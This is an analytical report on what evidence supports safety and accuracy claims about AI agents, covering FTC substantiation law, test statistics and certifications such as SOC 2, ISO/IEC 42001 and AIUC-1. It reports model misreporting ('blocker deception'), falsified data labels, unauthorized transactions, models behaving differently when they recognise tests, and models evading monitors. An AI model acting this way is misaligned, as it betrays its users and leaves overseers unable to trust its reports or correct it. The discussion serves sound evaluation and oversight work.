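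The *benefits of a truthful claim* favor requiring less evidence. Suppliers and customers gain from knowing which agents pay reliably, and if the law demanded too much evidence, a small firm with a good agent might have to keep quiet about it. This argument is weaker when evidence costs little, and some of it costs very little here. The firm has old invoices for which it knows the correct payee and amount, and a single day's work supplies 10,000 of them. It can run the agent on these without moving money and count the mistakes. The *cost* rises if the firm also wants to test the agent against fraud, because someone has to invent convincing frauds.

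Together, these five factors would justify asking for an error rate measured on realistic invoices, including some attempted fraud. The firm should test the agent as deployed and retest it after significant changes. These tests would only provide evidence about wrong payments, but a supplier could also take "safe" to mean that the agent won't leak the supplier's bank details. The firm would need evidence for that too, or it would need to make a narrower claim.

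### When the profession has no settled tests

The sixth factor, what experts consider reasonable, is the hardest to apply, and the definitions in the Workado order also depend on it. Crowell & Moring wrote in May 2025 that the standards of evidence for AI performance claims were "still being developed", and NIST has taken a similar view of evaluation methods. If experts have no generally accepted way to test agents, it isn't clear what evidence a company could hold to satisfy the FTC.

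On a strict interpretation, a company without an accepted test can't make the claim at all. *FTC v. QT*, a 2008 appeals court decision about a bracelet advertised as relieving pain, offers some support for this. The court wrote that "proof is what separates an effect new to science from a swindle", so novelty doesn't excuse a lack of evidence. But the bracelet was an easier case, because medicine already had an accepted way to test for pain relief, while people disagree about how to test agents.

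The standard can't be read so leniently that it accepts whatever most vendors do. The definition requires the profession to accept that a method gives accurate and reliable results, and a popular benchmark may not give them. The method that got a perfect score on part of CatchBench by looking at the order of an agent's tools would fail this condition even if every vendor used it.

The profession can probably agree on what makes a test good before it agrees on a standard test. Detecting AI-written text was also a young field when the FTC acted against Workado, and the FTC didn't wait for an official benchmark. Its list of records draws on ordinary good practice in machine learning: keeping test data separate from training data, making the test data resemble real use, and keeping every analysis. Few specialists would dispute any of these practices. The order also refers to "relevant fields"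 in the plural. For the invoice agent, one of those fields is accounting, where comparing payments with bank statements is a long-accepted way to find errors.

This approach works well for claims about things people can count. It is much less helpful for a claim such as "our agent has no hidden objectives", because there is no agreed way to rule them out and the ingredients of a good accuracy test don't provide one. It also catches large discrepancies, such as the one between 53 and 98 percent, more easily than small ones. If one competent team found that fraudsters fooled the invoice agent once in a thousand attempts and another found once in fifty, the standard wouldn't determine which team was right, but it would at least stop the firm from advertising the first result while ignoring the second.

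The FTC's policy statement on homeopathic drugs suggests that disclosure is another option when no accepted evidence supports a claim. A seller may advertise such a drug if the advertisement effectively tells consumers that no scientific evidence shows that it works, and that the claim rests only on theories from the 1700s that most modern medical experts reject. The disclosure must stand out and be close to the claim. The FTC doubts that many sellers will manage this, because the disclosure conflicts with the claim that the product works. It advises sellers to survey consumers about how they understood the advertisement.

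An agent vendor could try something similar by publishing what its staff looked for and did not find, with a prominent warning that no accepted test can rule the problem out. The FTC hasn't addressed whether that would be enough for AI. The vendor's position seems better than the homeopath's, because a limited search is still some evidence.

### Whom the order binds

The Workado order binds Workado, its successors, and its staff and others who work with it and have notice of the order. The order covers only products that detect AI-generated content, so its evidence rules wouldn't apply to claims about a payment agent, even if Workado sold one.

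Other companies can treat the order as a good indication of what the FTC expects, but it doesn't require them to keep test protocols. They are still subject to Section 5 and the reasonable-basis requirement, which apply to advertisers generally. The main difference is that their duties are less specific. An AI vendor outside the order must have adequate evidence, but has to work out for itself what "adequate" means.

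### Rytr and the change of policy

The FTC's approach to AI has changed since 2024, when it acted against Rytr, a company whose AI writing tool could generate customer reviews. The FTC alleged that Rytr gave users the means to deceive people and that the review service was unfair. Rytr agreed to an order barring it from offering such a service. In December 2025 the FTC reopened the case and set the order aside. DiResta (2026) recounts the FTC's reasons in *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation*. The complaint had not alleged that Rytr wrote deceptive material itself, that the tool was inherently deceptive, or that Rytr knew or had reason to know that users would break the law with it. The FTC concluded that the complaint didn't support finding a violation of Section 5, and that keeping the order would unduly burden AI innovation.

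This does little to weaken the duty to have evidence, because the case against Rytr was about what users might do with a tool, whereas Workado had put a number in its own advertising. In July 2025 the Trump administration, in its AI Action Plan, told the FTC to review its existing orders and seek changes to any that unduly burdened AI innovation. The FTC still made the Workado order final the following month, by a vote of 3–0, under chairman Andrew Ferguson, who had dissented from the Rytr order. DiResta describes this as a "dual approach", in which the FTC avoids restricting AI tools merely because people could misuse them but continues to pursue deceptive claims about what the tools can do.

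In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement that takes the idea of implied claims further. The FTC argues that AI companies have marketed their systems as tools designed to give the best answer they can. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit notes in *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026) that the FTC quotes the companies' own marketing to show this. A company that secretly steers its system toward some other objective could therefore be deceiving its users. Ordinary errors are different because they come from the limits of the technology. But DiResta points out that a company may still deceive people if it misrepresents how likely errors are.

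The proposal is mainly about ideology. The FTC (2026) refers to companies that distort outputs for "undisclosed ideological objectives", and argues that federal law may override state laws that push companies to alter outputs, such as Colorado's AI law. The same reasoning could also apply to agents. If a vendor advertises a shopping agent as working for the user, and the agent quietly favors stores that pay the vendor, the vendor has hidden an objective that users would want to know about. Disclosure could fix this, but Inside Privacy (2026), a law firm's blog, reports that the proposal requires disclosure prominent enough to change what consumers expect, so a line in the terms of service wouldn't be enough.

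The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) is still only a proposal. Two commissioners, the only ones voting, approved its publication, and the comment period closed on July 31, 2026. The Federal Register still listed it as proposed at the end of August, and the FTC appears to have issued no final version by early December. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, wants it withdrawn. In *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) object that the government may not make itself the judge of truth. Even a final version would have limited force, because BCLP's *Ctrl + Alt + Deceive?* (2026) explains that a policy statement is normally the least binding kind of agency guidance.

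### Policy papers and research posts

AI companies make many of their safety claims in system cards, safety frameworks and research posts rather than in advertisements. How far advertising law applies to these documents is disputed. The Workado order applies to claims made in connection with "advertising, promotion, offering for sale, or sale". Claims on a product page clearly qualify. A company could argue that a research post is a contribution to science, or that a policy paper is political speech, and the US Constitution protects both more strongly than advertising. A regulator could reply that the company publishes them partly to win customers.

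The FTC has at least shown interest in such material. In an earlier investigation, it demanded that OpenAI hand over all "advertisements or public statements" about the capabilities and accuracy of its products, and everything it had published about their limitations and risks, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Investigates Possible ChatGPT Harms*. But a demand for documents doesn't establish that each one is an advertisement. In comments on the July proposal, the industry group ACT (2026) urged the FTC to keep deception separate from "legitimate product design, safety practices, disclosures".

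Zweifel-Keegan, in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, takes a broader view of the FTC's power, arguing that it can enforce the voluntary safety commitments that leading AI developers made at the White House in September 2026. That is plausible for a specific promise that customers rely on, but less so for a paper that describes a company's research plans. How a company uses a document probably matters more than its title, so a cautious finding in a research post could become an advertising claim once the company quotes it on a sales page.

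A company that only uses an agent may also fall partly outside the doctrine, which concerns claims about "the item or service advertised". If the invoice firm sells furniture and tells its suppliers that its payment agent is safe, it isn't selling them the agent. The FTC would have to argue that the statement affected the suppliers' decision to do business with the firm.

A current FTC investigation may clarify some of this. The agency confirmed on September 30, 2026 that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over potential risks to consumers (CBS News, *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*). Zweifel-Keegan notes that Ferguson had said a few days earlier that "audit trails tell the real story" when agents cause harm, and concludes that companies will in effect need detailed, unalterable logs to withstand FTC scrutiny. But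 Ferguson's conference remark isn't a rule, and an unalterable log can still be incomplete.

In October the FTC followed up with formal demands for documents, first reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). The document demands cover security incidents, safeguarding practices and marketing materials, according to Curi's unnamed source, cited in Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). With these documents, the FTC could compare what the companies told customers about their safeguards with what they knew at the time.

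## What test results can support

An advertised error rate almost certainly needs a test to support it, and the lowest rate a test can support depends mainly on the number of trials. A trial is one attempt at a task, such as paying one invoice, that either succeeds or fails.

### What a clean test proves

Suppose the invoice agent has an unknown failure rate *p*, and the firm runs *n* independent trials, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the others. Each trial succeeds with probability 1 − *p*, so all of them succeed with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The higher the failure rate, the more surprising a clean result would be. Statisticians usually draw the line where a clean result would have only a 5 percent chance. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the 95 percent upper limit:

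*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three, and it works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the true failure rate were above the limit, the firm would have had less than a 5 percent chance of seeing no failures. This doesn't mean there is a 95 percent chance that the failure rate is below the limit, because that chance also depends on how reliable the agent seemed before the test.

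*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives the limits for 20 and 50 trials. The other rows in this table follow from the same formula, and the last column applies each limit to the firm's 10,000 daily payments.

| Clean trials | Upper limit on failure rate | Wrong payments this allows |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 1,390 a day |
| 50 | 5.8% | 580 a day |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 a day |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 a day |
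| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 every 100 days |

The firm therefore needs about 3,000 trials without a wrong payment to advertise "fewer than one wrong payment in a thousand". A claim of one in a million needs about 3 million such trials, as many payments as the agent makes in 300 days. A single failure raises the requirement for the one-in-a-thousand claim to roughly 4,700 trials.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how often an unsafe model would pass a safety test. A model that produces harmful output once in a thousand prompts has a 59% chance of producing none on a 520-prompt test, the size of one widely used benchmark. If the rate is one in a hundred, the chance falls to 0.5%. A clean result is therefore strong evidence against common failures but very weak evidence against rare ones. Kaur works at a security vendor's research lab, but anyone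 can check this arithmetic.

A clean result also means little if the test is too easy. If the invoice firm tests its agent on very crude frauds, even a bad agent will pass. Kaur recommends a positive control, running the same test on a system known to have the problem. The firm could remove the agent's instruction to verify bank accounts and see how many of the frauds then succeed. According to Kaur, AI developers routinely build such systems but almost never publish how often their tests detect the problem.

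Companies often leave out the number of trials. In its announcement *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reported that the new model went beyond its authorized target "in 0% of cases" in one test, compared with 48% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It didn't give the number of trials alongside these figures. Zero failures in 20 trials and zero in 3,000 are both reported as 0%, but the one-sided 95% upper confidence limits on the failure rate are 13.9% and 0.1%. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with the exact numbers of failures and trials.

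### When trials repeat one another

Testers often run the same scenario many times because a model can respond differently each time. Suppose the invoice firm runs each of 50 scenarios 20 times. The resulting 1,000 trials aren't independent. An agent that handles a scenario correctly once will probably do so again, so each repeat adds less information than a new scenario would.

Statisticians describe this with a correlation *ρ*, which is 0 if runs of the same scenario are unrelated and 1 if they always have the same result. With *m* runs per scenario, the usual correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. If *m* is 20 and *ρ* is 0.5, the divisor is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5, so the 1,000 trials count as about 95 independent ones. The upper limit rises from 0.3% to about 3%, or roughly 300 wrong payments a day.

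This correction is only a rough guide, as Kaur warns. A better method is a beta-binomial model, which gives each scenario its own failure rate. With the same correlation, the limit under that model is about 1.7%. If every run of a scenario had the same result, the firm would effectively have only 50 trials and a limit of 5.8%. All of these limits are several times the one the firm would get by treating its trials as independent.

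The firm can't estimate the correlation from a clean test, since every run had the same result. It would have to assume a value or estimate one from an earlier version that sometimes failed. It would usually do better to test 1,000 different invoices once each. A human tester's attacks can also be correlated. If an expert tries a hundred attacks and bases each one on the agent's last response, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial.

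### From the test to the job

The limits above apply only to the test conditions. Kaur points out that a clean test puts no limit on failures in real use unless something links the test to that use. An agent might fail only on handwritten invoices, which could be absent from the test and common in the firm's mail. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) call this link the "transport assumption" and note that their own audit method doesn't test it. The firm has to defend this assumption separately, and the assumption can fail in several ways.

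The firm may no longer be using the version it tested. On September 22, 2026, OpenAI added safety results for two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, to an existing system card. Fifteen days later it published *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a separate card for updated versions. A vendor that switched to the updates but kept citing the September results would have been advertising tests of a different model.

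The agent's tools, permissions and instructions must also match those tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows how much instructions can matter. OpenAI tested its models in simulated workplace software, with and without a policy that told them when to ask the user for confirmation. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unauthorized transactions was 38.0% without the policy and 7.4% with it. For GPT-6 Astra, the rates were 6.8% and 4.3%. OpenAI designed these tasks to invite mistakes, so they don't show how often the models go wrong in ordinary use. But if a vendor tested GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy and a customer then deleted it, the actual rate could be about five times the vendor's figure.

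The test tasks also have to resemble the real ones, and with Workado's detector they didn't. Kaur compared two popular sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real user queries. The test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. Most of the queries came from ordinary users, though, so this doesn't show that the test prompts are unlike real attacks.

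OpenAI tried to narrow this gap by replaying 54,218 coding tasks from its own employees while another model simulated the tools. Its monitor flagged serious misbehavior in 34 of GPT-6 Astra's runs (0.063%) and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's (0.135%). OpenAI cautions that these results are more useful for judging risk inside the company than outside it, because customers use the model differently.

Agents get many more attempts in use than in a test. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues consider a dangerous task with four stages. Testers give the agent ten attempts at each stage, and all of them fail. If any failure sends the agent back to the start, these results support the claim that the agent has at most a 1% chance of finishing the task within 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same results support that claim for only 10 attempts. A firm that lets its agent save notes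 and files should probably assume that the agent keeps its progress.

Attackers can also try repeatedly and learn from their failures. In OpenAI's own tests of hidden malicious instructions, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of attempts. Even if an attacker learned nothing, 1,000 independent attempts at that rate would have about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. In separate tests, the security firm Gray Swan estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts per scenario would succeed against GPT-6 Astra 8.5% of the time, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but it doesn't support a claim of immunity. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) proves that a finite test can't rule out an attacker who waits until the test is over.

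### Models that recognize tests

A model may behave differently when it recognizes that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) reports that leading models can tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use with accuracy well above chance. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence that models also recognize tests while taking them. Anthropic found internal signs of test recognition in about 26% of problems from a standard coding benchmark, but in fewer than 1% of real conversations.

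Recognizing a test can change how a model behaves. When OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, suppressed a model's reasoning about being tested, the model covertly misbehaved more often. Vishwarupe and colleagues illustrate the danger with invented numbers. In their example, a model schemes in 5% of test runs, below a safety threshold of 10%, but the test setting lowers the rate by 20 percentage points, so the real rate is 25%. Running more trials would only measure the misleading 5% more precisely.

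Apollo's tests of GPT-6 Astra show why a large sample with no misbehavior may not be enough to support a safety claim. In a simulated research task, the model falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 ordinary runs, and in none of 20,000 runs where the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause. If those 20,000 runs were independent, the 95% upper limit on the falsification rate would be about 0.015%. But across Apollo's tests, the model's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one setting and 50.6% at the highest setting. Because of these mentions and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehavior weren't substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction.

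Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. The UK's AI Security Institute gave GPT-6 Astra difficult security challenges in a simulated environment. The model went outside the permitted scope in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. It often considered that the environment might be simulated, sometimes correctly. The institute doesn't yet know whether the model would have done the same if it had believed the targets were real.

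One partial check is to compare how often a model mentions being tested during evaluations and in real traffic, as the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) does. A much higher rate in evaluations suggests that the tests look artificial, but the report warns that a model may recognize a test without mentioning it. In OpenAI's replayed coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra had about 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol, even after OpenAI excluded runs in which either model mentioned a test. This makes test awareness a less likely explanation for the improvement, but these models too may have recognized tests without mentioning them. OpenAI also found that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs of recognizing evaluations, as quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

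A test can also miss failures if it relies on the agent's own reports. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that in two tests the new models failed to mention obstacles, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. Extra instructions in OpenAI's coding agent substantially reduced these omissions. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls the behavior "blocker deception". An invoice agent that couldn't open a purchase order might pay the invoice anyway and report it as processed. The firm should score its tests by comparing the payments with the correct answers, rather than by counting the problems the agent admits.

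### Claims that something is absent

Evaluation awareness is particularly troublesome for absence claims, such as "our agent has no hidden objectives". Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that tests of behavior can't establish such claims. Their argument has five premises:

1. Laws and standards increasingly ask for evidence that models have no hidden objectives, won't escape human control and can't cause a catastrophe.
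2. The evidence comes mainly from tests of behavior, which record what a model does and not how it works inside.
3. A model that hides a property during tests can leave the same record as a model that doesn't have it.
4. Passing such tests therefore can't establish that the property is absent.
5. Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, isn't mature enough to close the gap on its own.

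Seth and Sankarapu conclude that regulators are accepting "fragile assurance". They call a safety claim fragile if an independent party can't reproducibly check it under comparable conditions, or if the structure of the evidence doesn't support the claim. A fragile claim may still be true. The definition is broad enough to cover even the invoice firm's measured error rate, if nobody outside the firm could repeat the test.

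They sort claims by the evidence that each needs:

| Type of claim | Tests of behavior | Evidence from inside the model |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on bias or robustness | Sufficient | Not needed |
| A capability is present | Sufficient | Not needed |
| No hidden objective | Insufficient | Needed |
| No deception | Insufficient | Needed |

The table has no row for the absence of a dangerous capability, although the paper's argument covers it. Showing that a model can do something takes one success, while showing that it can't is much harder. Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a report with more than 100 contributors, likewise write that current tests are "not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour". They add that the worst behavior found in a test is typically only a lower bound on the worst the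 model could do.

The first premise is the weakest. Seth and Sankarapu surveyed 21 laws, standards and voluntary frameworks, but checked only four against the primary legal text. California's SB-53, for example, requires developers to report how they assess catastrophic risks. They infer from this that developers must be able to show that their models have no hidden objectives, which is a much stronger demand. They acknowledge that some regulators may deliberately ask for a responsible process rather than proof. But if a company advertises that its models have no hidden objectives, the rest of the argument applies to it whatever the law requires.

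The third premise resembles Zhao's lemma about identical records. It holds for a model that hides its objective perfectly, but a real model may fail to recognize some tests or make mistakes while hiding. Clean results from varied, realistic tests should therefore make a hidden objective somewhat less likely, but nobody knows by how much, because that depends on how well the model can hide.

Seth and Sankarapu accept that tests of behavior are enough for narrower claims. They also address the objection that industries such as aviation manage serious risks with imperfect evidence, noting that engineers understand how aircraft fail much better than anyone understands how advanced AI models do. For the invoice firm, a careful test can therefore support a claim about wrong payments, but not one about the model's intentions.

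Other critics doubt that interpretability can supply the missing evidence. Seth and Sankarapu cite an experiment in which simple classifiers, trained on a model's internal activity, caught 95–99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. The experiment required access to the model's internals, which outside assessors usually lack. Seth and Sankarapu concede that developers could train a model to pass such checks without making it safer. They propose voluntary trials that combine three kinds of internal evidence, and say governments should ask for narrower claims if the trials fail.

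Research results give the critics some support. Seth and Sankarapu report that Google's AI lab DeepMind has turned from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models toward more pragmatic methods. In several studies, sparse autoencoders, a tool for splitting a model's internal activity into separate features, did worse on practical tasks than simple classifiers like those in the deception experiment. Seth and Sankarapu treat Anthropic as the main exception. In one exercise, teams with interpretability tools were better at uncovering a model's hidden objective than a team denied access to the data, but those teams, too, had unusually favorable access. Adding an interpretability test is therefore not enough to support a company's claim of "no hidden objectives."

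Two employees of Lexsi Labs, a commercial AI lab, wrote the paper, and the company may benefit if regulators ask for more than tests of behavior. This possible conflict of interest doesn't refute the argument, and the paper openly describes the weaknesses of interpretability.

AI control researchers offer the more practical reply of limiting the damage a model can do, whatever its objectives. Seth and Sankarapu correctly respond that this leaves claims about the model itself unproven, but the invoice firm seldom needs to make such claims. If its payment system rejects every unapproved transfer over $5,000, the firm can test that limit directly, and the limit works the same way whether or not the model has hidden objectives.

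### Incidents and monitoring in use

Monitoring avoids much of the transport problem because the trials are the agent's actual work. The invoice agent makes 300,000 payments in a 30-day month. If the firm found no wrong ones and the payments were independent, the upper limit on the failure rate would be 0.001%, or one wrong payment every ten days.

This assumes that the firm would have noticed every failure. If it notices only a fraction *d* of them, the limit becomes about 3/(*nd*). A firm that relies on complaints from suppliers, and hears about only one in ten wrong payments, can support a limit no lower than 0.01%, or one wrong payment a day. It can estimate *d* by planting known errors in its records and measuring what fraction its staff find. Checking every payment against the bank's records and the original invoice would probably catch far more errors than waiting for complaints.

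Incident counts also need a denominator, such as the number of payments the agent made. "No reported incidents" could describe 300 payments or 3 million, and it could mean that nobody was checking for incidents. A count can rise because the firm improved its monitoring, even as the agent gets safer.

Monitors that are themselves AI models have further limits. OpenAI monitors all of GPT-6 Astra's tool use for misaligned behavior, including when customers use it. Its system card reports that the model's written reasoning reveals less about misbehavior than its predecessor's did, and that the model can sometimes evade monitors when testers instruct it to. A low number of flags is therefore weak evidence unless the company also publishes how often its monitor catches known problems. Monitors also raise false alarms, and only false alarms and synthetic tests have ever triggered OpenAI's most severe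 category.

Monitoring takes time too, so it can't support a claim made on launch day. It can support later claims only while the agent stays much the same. If the invoice firm's vendor replaces the model every month, no version will make more than about 300,000 payments. Even with perfect detection and no failures, the strongest claim the firm could support is that no more than one payment in 100,000 is wrong. To claim one in a million, it would need to pool ten months of records and show that the versions fail at similar rates.

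## What a control framework lets an organization say

A firm that can't yet pool ten months of payment records can still describe its safeguards. It might advertise that an employee approves every large payment, or that an outside auditor has examined its controls. These claims usually require less evidence than an error rate, but they are easy to overstate because "we have this control" can mean several things.

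### Four statements about one control

The invoice firm has a rule that an employee must approve any payment over $5,000. The firm could mean any of the following:

- The rule has a sound design. If everyone followed it, the agent could not make a large payment alone.
- The rule is in place. The payment system really does hold large payments until someone approves them.
- The rule worked throughout a period. Every payment over $5,000 last year had an approval before the money left.
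- The rule reduced harm. Less money went to the wrong accounts than would have without it.

An auditor can judge the rule's design from the written policy and check the system's settings in an afternoon. Showing that the rule was applied all year requires the year's records, or a good sample of them, and showing that it reduced harm requires a comparison. The firm could plant 200 wrong invoices over $5,000 and count how many its employees reject. If they reject ten, the approval step catches 5% of these errors, even if the approval log is complete.

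The same written control can also work very differently in different systems. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, sort 1,200 questions to British prime ministers into 21 topics, using eight setups that differed in details such as the wording of the prompt. A hypothetical rule sending any answer with a confidence score below 0.99 to a person for review would have flagged between 0.9% and 41.0% of answers, depending on the setup. Some of this spread probably comes from how the software extracted the scores, but a written policy wouldn't show that either.

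### SOC 2

In a SOC 2 examination, an independent accountant assesses a service company's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). The company gets a report with the accountant's opinion and, as arc42's *SOC 2* points out, no certificate, so "SOC 2 certified" is inaccurate. A furniture maker that uses an agent to pay its own bills isn't selling a service, so the SOC 2 report would normally cover the controls of the agent's vendor.

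A Type 1 report covers a single date. The *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025) from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, covers the description of METR's own system and the design of its controls as of August 1, 2025, for security only. A report like this supports claims about design and, through the system description, about what was in place that day, but it provides no evidence that anyone followed the controls after that date.

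A Type 2 report covers a period, such as the year to November 30, 2025 in Mango Practice's *Mango 2025 Type 2 SOC 2 Final Report* (2026). The accountant also gives an opinion on whether the controls "operated effectively" throughout the period, and lists the tests and their results, according to *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022), a table on the US Labor Department's website. Neither type of report measures whether the controls reduced harm.

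SOC 2 has five categories of criteria: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. None of them is safety. Processing integrity is the closest for an invoice agent, and the accounting firm Baker Tilly describes it as processing that is "complete, valid, accurate, timely, and authorized". A Type 2 report in this category would be useful evidence about payments, but a company can leave the category out. Salesforce's *SOC 3* page lists a March 2026 report on Agentforce, its platform for building agents, and describes its SOC 3 reports as covering security, availability and confidentiality. A customer can learn from such a report how well Salesforce protects data, but not whether the agents do their tasks correctly.

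The company also partly sets the standard it is judged against. The accountant judges whether the controls gave reasonable assurance that the company met its "service commitments and system requirements". If a vendor has promised only to encrypt data and keep its service running, it has made no promise about paying the right supplier that the accountant could examine.

SOC 2 reports are meant for readers who already understand the system, such as customers and regulators. A SOC 3 report is a shorter version for the public, and companies can use it in marketing, according to an older AICPA brochure, *Service Organization Control Reports*. The AICPA also licenses logos. According to Probo (2026), a compliance company, a business must register to use the SOC 2 logo, can't use it if the accountant's opinion is qualified, and must remove it after 12 months without a new report. Probo adds that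 many companies ignore the registration rule because nobody has enforced it.

Even a properly licensed logo gives a buyer little information. According to the AICPA's *SOC Logos for Service Organizations* (2026), any company with a SOC 1, SOC 2 or SOC 3 report may use the general logo, and SOC 1 covers controls relevant to customers' financial reporting. A buyer needs the report itself to learn its type, period and categories.

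### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001 applies to an organization's AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and reviews that govern its use of AI. According to the certification company DQS, a certifier audits this system in two stages and then checks it periodically. In its *ISO/IEC 42001:2023*, the certifier SQS describes a three-year cycle with an audit every year.

The certificate supports a claim that the organization has a working process for choosing and reviewing its controls, but not that a particular control, such as the approval of large payments, worked all year. A company can run its management system well and still decide, after a proper review, to accept a high risk of wrong payments.

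ISO, the international body that publishes the standard with IEC, leaves certification to outside certifiers, and accreditation bodies can vouch for the certifiers' competence. A separate standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets rules for bodies that certify AI management systems. It covers conflicts of interest and requires auditors to know about AI, according to *ISO/IEC 42006:2025*, a summary by iTeh, which sells standards. But accreditation is optional, so a buyer should check whether the certifier has it. ISO recommends a public database, CertSearch, for verifying accredited certificates.

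Certifiers' advertising rules bar companies from presenting management system certification as product certification. Bureau Veritas tells companies certified to several management standards, including ISO 27001 on information security, that the mark covers "your management system, not your products". Amtivo tells clients not to use certification to endorse products or mislead people about its scope. ISO once published guidance warning holders of quality and environmental certificates never to suggest that a product was certified.

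Actual publicity can be looser. OpenAI states on its trust page that "our products" are certified to ISO 27001 and three related standards. This probably means that the certified management system covers those products, but a reader could easily think that ChatGPT itself is certified. *You have completed ISO/IEC 42001 certification*, from the certifier A-LIGN, gives new certificate holders a ready-made social media post about their commitment to "#datasecurity and mitigating #cybersecurity risks", which poorly describes a standard for managing AI. A-LIGN also recommends a confidentiality agreement before a company shares its certificate, because the certificate contains sensitive information. The public may therefore see the post but not what the certificate covers.

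### The NIST AI Risk Management Framework

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary guidance. It organizes risk management into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) and lists safety among the characteristics of trustworthy AI. But it has "no direct certification path", as the security executive Zeltser notes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*.

A company may say that it uses the framework. This is a claim about process, and the company can support it with its own risk assessments and decisions. It would be false for the company to call itself "NIST-certified". Using the framework doesn't establish any of the four statements about the approval rule, although a company that takes the "measure" function seriously might gather the evidence for them.

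### AIUC-1

AIUC-1 comes closest to the invoice firm's concerns because its 51 current requirements deal with AI agents directly. The startup behind it, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), described the certification process in its *Response to Consultation*, submitted in July 2026 to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. Outside auditors accredited by AIUC assess the controls of the company seeking certification. AIUC runs the technical tests, reviews all the material and issues the certificate.

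AIUC gives the example of an agent that attempts an unauthorized refund or uses the wrong payment tool. The company would provide the agent's transaction limits, the records of its tool calls and the settings that restrict its tools. Testers would then try to make the agent take unauthorized actions, a test the standard requires at least every three months. This is better evidence about an agent than a general security audit, since testers try to make the agent itself break its limits.

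But some safeguards that the public might expect are optional under AIUC-1, including human approval of sensitive actions, ways for users to pause or stop the agent, and logs that reveal tampering or missing entries. A vendor can therefore hold the certificate even if no person approves any of its agent's payments.

The requirements also don't set a maximum failure rate for the tool tests. They call for qualified testers, a defined method and a record of what the company fixed. Myctrl.tools, which republishes the requirements, lists a report on methods, findings and repairs as typical evidence. AIUC may apply a threshold when it reviews the results, but a buyer can't tell from the published requirements how often a certified agent failed.

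AIUC writes the standard, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells insurance that depends on them, and these roles could conflict. The Cloud Security Alliance adds that AIUC's team helps companies fix gaps before testing them, so AIUC partly tests its own advice. Zeltser compares this to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which took payment from the companies they rated. AIUC's founders respond that they would lose money if certified agents caused insured losses. That gives them an incentive to test strictly, but probably only for harms the insurance covers.

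BSI, which performs one of the audits, advertises the certificate in *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* as helping companies demonstrate that their agents are "safe, secure, and reliable enough for real-world enterprise deployment". AIUC is more careful, writing in its response to the Financial Stability Board that certification shouldn't "imply a guarantee of safety". A vendor would be wise to copy AIUC's wording rather than BSI's.

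### What the scope can leave out

A company can exclude systems from an assessment. Sensiba's *Defining Your ISO/IEC 42001 Audit Scope* explains that organizations define the scope of their own management system, so a company might include an agent that answers staff questions but not one that pays invoices. Zeltser notes that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", which lets the vendor decide which agent, tools and data to submit. A buyer who sees the AIUC-1 trustmark on a company's listing in the Cloud Security Alliance's registry might assume the trustmark covers every agent the company sells.

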